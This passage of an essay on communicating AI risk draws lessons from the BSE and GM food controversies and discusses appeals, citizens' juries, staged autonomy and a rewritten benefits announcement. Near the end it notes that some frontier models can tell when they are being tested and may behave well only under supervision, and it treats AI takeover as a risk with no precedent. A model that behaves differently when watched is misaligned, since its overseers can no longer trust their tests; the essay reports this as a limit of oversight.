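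Later studies confirmed the pattern but suggested that it depends partly on what people already think. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect on average, but people with clear views mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news also had more effect than good news among people with intermediate attitudes, so existing views don't explain the whole pattern. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) similarly found in two surveys that both the kind of news and people's initial trust mattered.

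The pattern can reverse. Eiser and White presented similar news about the nuclear industry and about drug companies, which people viewed less negatively. For drug companies, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it.

They also sorted Slovic's items into single events and standing policies, and found that the gap between good and bad news was much smaller for policies.

| Average change in trust in a nuclear plant | Single event | Standing policy |
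|---|---|---|
| Good news | +2.50 | +3.64 |
| Bad news | −5.10 | −4.35 |

This suggests that an agency would gain more trust by announcing that a person will review every refusal than by telling the story of one family whose payment arrived early. A second set of items in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) gave a similar result. But people in these studies predicted how imaginary news would affect them, and they may be poor judges of that. When Eiser and colleagues surveyed people living near a British nuclear plant before and after the Chernobyl disaster, opposition grew only modestly.

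Slovic's principle is therefore a reasonable warning for industries that people already distrust, which now include AI, but it isn't a general law. Good news about AI will probably have the most effect on people who already like it and need the least reassurance.

### British beef

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. For the next decade, the government repeatedly told the public that beef was safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to people as a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which is also fatal.

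The official BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that the government hadn't lied, and that ministers and officials believed the risk to humans was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry nevertheless called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the announcement came, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

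Some of the reassurances that beef was safe were true only if slaughterhouses followed the rules that kept potentially infectious parts of cattle out of food, and officials left out that condition. The BSE Inquiry found that people therefore took them to mean that BSE couldn't infect humans at all.

The reassurance also coincided with weak precautions. The government had introduced safeguards in case BSE was dangerous to people, but it didn't explain this possibility to those who had to enforce them. Many believed there was no threat to human life, which affected how rigorously they applied the rules. Officials could make the same mistake with AI if they tell the public that a person checks every decision, but the people doing the checking also hear that the system hardly ever fails.

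By February 2025, 178 people in the UK had died of vCJD (National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit, 2025), or roughly one in 330,000 of a population of about 58 million. Officials who called the risk to an individual remote were arguably right, but they couldn't have known it. As late as 2000, some scientists thought more than 100,000 deaths were possible, and the precautions that officials played down may have kept the number of deaths low.

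Overreaction would also have been expensive. The Telegraph reported that BSE had cost taxpayers more than £5 billion and led to the precautionary slaughter of 4.4 million cattle. Lord Phillips, who chaired the BSE inquiry, still criticised an approach "whose object was sedation". According to the Health Foundation's summary, the inquiry recommended that governments take reasonable precautions and be open about a risk even when it seems unlikely.

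### Genetically modified food

The British campaign for GM food failed even though its main message about safety was probably right. In the summer of 1998, the American company Monsanto spent about £1 million on newspaper adverts, some of which invited readers to contact the company's critics. That autumn, a leaked report by Monsanto's pollster, Stanley Greenberg, described a collapse in public support. The Advertising Standards Authority later upheld some complaints about the adverts. By the end of 1999, most big supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food.

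This doesn't prove that the adverts backfired, since they appeared only two years after the BSE announcement, and a scientist's disputed claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats was in the news that August. But the campaign didn't produce acceptance. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, so British shoppers may have given up something useful for no gain in safety.

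In 2003 the British government sponsored a public debate called *GM Nation?*, which produced about 37,000 feedback forms. More than half of the people who returned them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. Respondents had chosen to take part, so they didn't represent the country. The organisers also recruited 77 people with no strong involvement in the issue to discuss it in small groups. As these people learned more, they saw some benefits more clearly but also worried more about unknown long-term effects. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* describes the debate as part of a wider change in which people have become less willing to accept official judgements on trust.

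The public's reaction to a message is a poor measure of its accuracy. Many people accepted the assurances about beef until evidence overturned them, while Monsanto failed to persuade people of a claim that later evidence supported.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Waiting for the first confirmed case before telling the public about the risk would be an even worse policy for AI takeover than it was for BSE. Scientists could learn about BSE by examining the brains of people who had died, but they have no past AI takeover to study, and if one happened, there might be no chance to apologize or hold an inquiry.

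AI also differs from GM crops and infected cattle in that it becomes more capable every few months. A finding that one variety of maize is safe remains useful for years, but a test of today's AI model is weaker evidence about its successor. Nobody could opt out of an AI takeover the way shoppers could avoid beef or look for food without GM ingredients.

The proposal is also weaker than the beef campaign, in which British officials at least talked about the thing people feared. An official who answers a question about takeover by describing software that sorts letters doesn't address takeover.

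### Measures and the evidence for them

Slovic's data give some support for publishing how an agency uses AI, including its failures. People said that access to a nuclear plant's records would raise their trust, and that a serious accident brought under control would lower it far less than a cover-up or falsified records. But more information doesn't necessarily calm people. In the chemical-spill experiment, extra technical detail had no effect. News of failures may also confirm what distrustful people already believe. The stronger reason to publish is that journalists, lawyers and researchers can then find mistakes the agency missed.

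Independent testing is valuable only if the testers can reach an unwelcome conclusion and somebody has to act on it. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people considered having a test for GM produce especially important for trusting regulation. In Slovic's study, a local board with the power to close the plant raised trust most, and a government inspector on the site also helped. The equivalent for AI would be a tester who can suspend a system, which goes well beyond the audits in the 2026 White House accord.

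Indirect evidence supports giving people a working right of appeal. In the British experiment on AI in public services, participants trusted the government less when they learned that AI also handled the first review of an objection. None of them read about a good appeals process, so the experiment doesn't measure how much one would help. Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents also valued making biotechnology companies liable for damage, which suggests that people want remedies as well as promises. An appeal works if people know about it, can manage while they wait for the answer, and can reach someone with the authority to change the decision.

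How staff treat people may matter as much as speed. Brookings' *For AI to make government work better, reduce risk and increase transparency* cites a survey of more than 13,000 American air passengers whose opinion of airport security had improved. Face recognition had helped shorten waits, but the improvement had more to do with professional and respectful staff. Brookings also recommends telling people when AI is involved in a decision and letting them opt out. An opt-out makes sense for face recognition, but a benefits agency can't offer one for fraud checks, so it needs a good appeals process.

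In public deliberation, ordinary people hear expert evidence and have time to consider it before giving their judgement. In 2019, British researchers and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, held two citizens' juries on AI, in Coventry and Manchester. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports that the jurors considered four imaginary uses of AI and had to choose between more accurate systems and ones that could explain their decisions. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys for transplant, but thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

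The juries' thirty-six members were too few to represent a country, and the organisers didn't measure fear of takeover. But unlike most polls, the juries produced a considered view of which uses of AI need an explanation. Officials who hold such events to calm people may be disappointed, as GM Nation? showed. They should also decide in advance what they will do if the participants say no.

Staged autonomy means letting an AI system act with less supervision only as evidence of its reliability builds up. Utah began such a pilot on 5 October 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Nolla Health's AI system can prescribe from a short list of topical acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and from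 then on they check a weekly sample.

The number of patients limits what doctors can learn from each stage. By the same arithmetic as for years without a takeover, if doctors found no serious errors in 100 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 such cases, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm, but not for a system that can stop someone's income. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000, doctors would need to find no serious errors in about 3,000 cases.

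The pilot is too new to show whether this approach makes patients safer or more trusting. An agency that copies it should decide in advance how many errors would send the system back to the previous stage, because a large number of patients alone doesn't show that the system works. The method has limits for frontier AI. Some models can tell when people are testing them, so they may behave well only when supervised. A single failure could also be too serious to treat as a lesson for the next stage.

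### A benefits announcement, rewritten

Suppose a benefits agency wants to announce that AI will help it find overpayments. Every figure and detail in this example is invented. The agency's press office drafts this:

> We are proud to introduce a state-of-the-art AI assistant that will help us protect public money and pay families faster. It is 98% accurate, and a human is always in control. There is no cause for concern.

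The system's 98% accuracy figure is true but nearly useless. Claimants need to know that half of the people the system flags have done nothing wrong. The agency tested the system on 200,000 past claims, of which 4,000 contained an overpayment. It flagged 3,000 of these and missed the other 1,000. It also flagged 3,000 correct claims, which brought its mistakes to 4,000, or 2% of all claims. A system that never flagged anyone would also be 98% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 4,000 overpayments.

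A better announcement would be:

> From 1 March, we will use an AI system to choose which housing benefit claims our staff check for overpayments. It compares the income you report with your employer's tax records. It cannot change or stop your payments. The system makes mistakes. When we tested it on 200,000 past claims, it picked out 6,000, half of which had been paid correctly, and missed 1,000 overpayments. The state auditor repeated the test and has published the results. If the system picks out your claim, a caseworker will tell you why and ask for your side before making a decision. We will keep paying you during the check. Our director and the state auditor can each switch the system off, and will do so if more than 60% of the claims it picks out in any month turn out to have been paid correctly. If you disagree with a decision, you can call us or visit any office within 60 days.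 Someone who was not involved in the decision will review it and answer within 15 working days. You will not have to repay anything until you have our answer. Every three months, we will publish the number of appeals, how many succeeded and any serious mistakes we found.

This version would probably worry some people more than the first, and it should, because they really could be falsely suspected. It also makes promises that outsiders can check. The agency can publish it only if the promises are true, so it may first have to hire reviewers, give the auditor access and change its rules on repayment. Sandman (1991) writes in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage* that organisations usually can't reduce outrage much until they change themselves.

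The announcement leaves out AI takeover because the agency's test provides no evidence about it. If a reporter asks about takeover, the spokesperson should explain that the test doesn't address it and refer the question to the officials who oversee frontier AI.
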